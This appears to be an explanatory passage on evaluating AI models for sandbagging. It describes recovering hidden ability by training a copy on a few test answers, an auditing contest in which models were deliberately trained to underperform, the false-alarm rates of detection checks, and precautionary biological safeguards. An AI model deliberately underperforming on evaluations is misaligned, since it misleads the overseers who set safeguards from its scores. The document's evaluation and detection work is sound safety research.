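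### Using further training to check a low score

An evaluator can check whether a model has abilities its test score doesn't show by training a copy of it on a few correct answers from the test, then giving the copy questions that weren't in the training. If training on one worked chemistry answer raises the score from 35% to 70%, the model must already have had most of the knowledge, because one answer can't teach it chemistry. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls this kind of training the most widely adopted way to recover hidden abilities.

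*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious. The second team had to identify which models had been trained to underperform.

In the first round, the investigators could question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity, but couldn't train them. With 160 person-hours, they classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. In the second round, they could also train the models, and they found the sandbagging model they had missed. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, which prompts alone had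 not done reliably.

But the investigators classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. A worked answer can show a model the expected format or lead it to reason for longer, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. Comparing the gain with that of a model known to be harmless can help.

This ambiguity matters much less for judging what the model can do than for judging whether it was sandbagging. When one example raises a score to 70%, the ability is easy to elicit, whatever kept the first score low, so the evaluator should use the higher score when deciding on safeguards.

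A score that stays low after training is better evidence of a real limit than the first low score, but it isn't proof. Taylor and colleagues used models based on a single version of Llama and deliberately trained them to underperform. They caution that training may restore performance more easily in such models than in one that started sandbagging without being deliberately trained to. Training also worked only with examples from the test in question. Outside evaluators can use this check only if the developer lets them train the model.

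### False alarms and missed capabilities

Even a fairly accurate check will raise many false alarms if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models sandbag, and the check flags 90% of them and 20% of the rest. It will flag 18 sandbagging models and 196 others, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

Whether to act on an 8% chance depends on what each mistake would cost. If acting prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the alarm is correct satisfies

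$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}},$$

where each *C* is the cost of that mistake. If missing a dangerous ability is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the evaluator should act on any probability above about 5%. For a company choosing a prompt, the two mistakes may cost about the same, and the threshold is 50%. A claim with a 29% chance of being true is therefore too weak to justify a new prompt but strong enough to justify more safety tests.

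False alarms also do harm, though. Stronger safeguards can stop biologists and security engineers from getting help with legitimate work, and delaying a release holds back useful features. An evaluator who raises too many alarms will also lose people's trust. In the first round of the sandbagging contest, the investigators accused every harmless model, so their accusations didn't help identify which models were safe.

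How much evidence an evaluator needs also depends on the action. Repeating a test on new questions may take a few hours, and training a copy of the model on a handful of answers doesn't take much longer, so even a weak result can justify these steps. Withholding a model for months requires better evidence, unless the possible harm is extreme.

Developers sometimes add safeguards before they are sure a model needs them. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the warning level on three of OpenAI's four tests of whether it could help a novice make a known biological threat, in one case only after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI applied the safeguards for a high-risk model, even though it thought that two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative and that laboratory studies with people might eventually change its conclusion. If the studies show that the safeguards weren't needed, OpenAI can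 relax them, but it couldn't undo the harm if someone had already used the model to make a weapon.
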